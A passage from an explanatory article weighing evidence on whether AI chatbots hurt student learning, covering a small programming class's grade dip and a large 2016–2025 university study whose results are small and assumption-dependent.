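The assignment scores can't confirm that students adapted well and learned as much as before, because scores were already near the top before AI arrived and students could resubmit until their code worked. Earlier students also had help from classmates, teaching assistants and the internet, so the chatbot may have replaced those sources of answers.

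A difference in final grades is harder to rule out. The 2024 average is 0.13 below that of the pre-AI class, or about 0.23 SD, slightly more than the loss from the plain chatbot in Turkey. With so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.6 SD to a gain of about 0.1 SD. Gains for some students may also have cancelled out losses for others.

A much larger study, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also leaves the question open. It covers 138,386 students at an American university from 2016 to 2025. If students were handing their work to AI, grades should have risen most in courses that rely on essays and problem sets done at home. The effects were small and depended on whether the researchers assumed the pandemic's influence on grades was lasting or temporary. Students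 may have delegated little, or instructors may have marked more strictly as the submitted work improved. Scores from the same unaided exam given every year would help distinguish these explanations.
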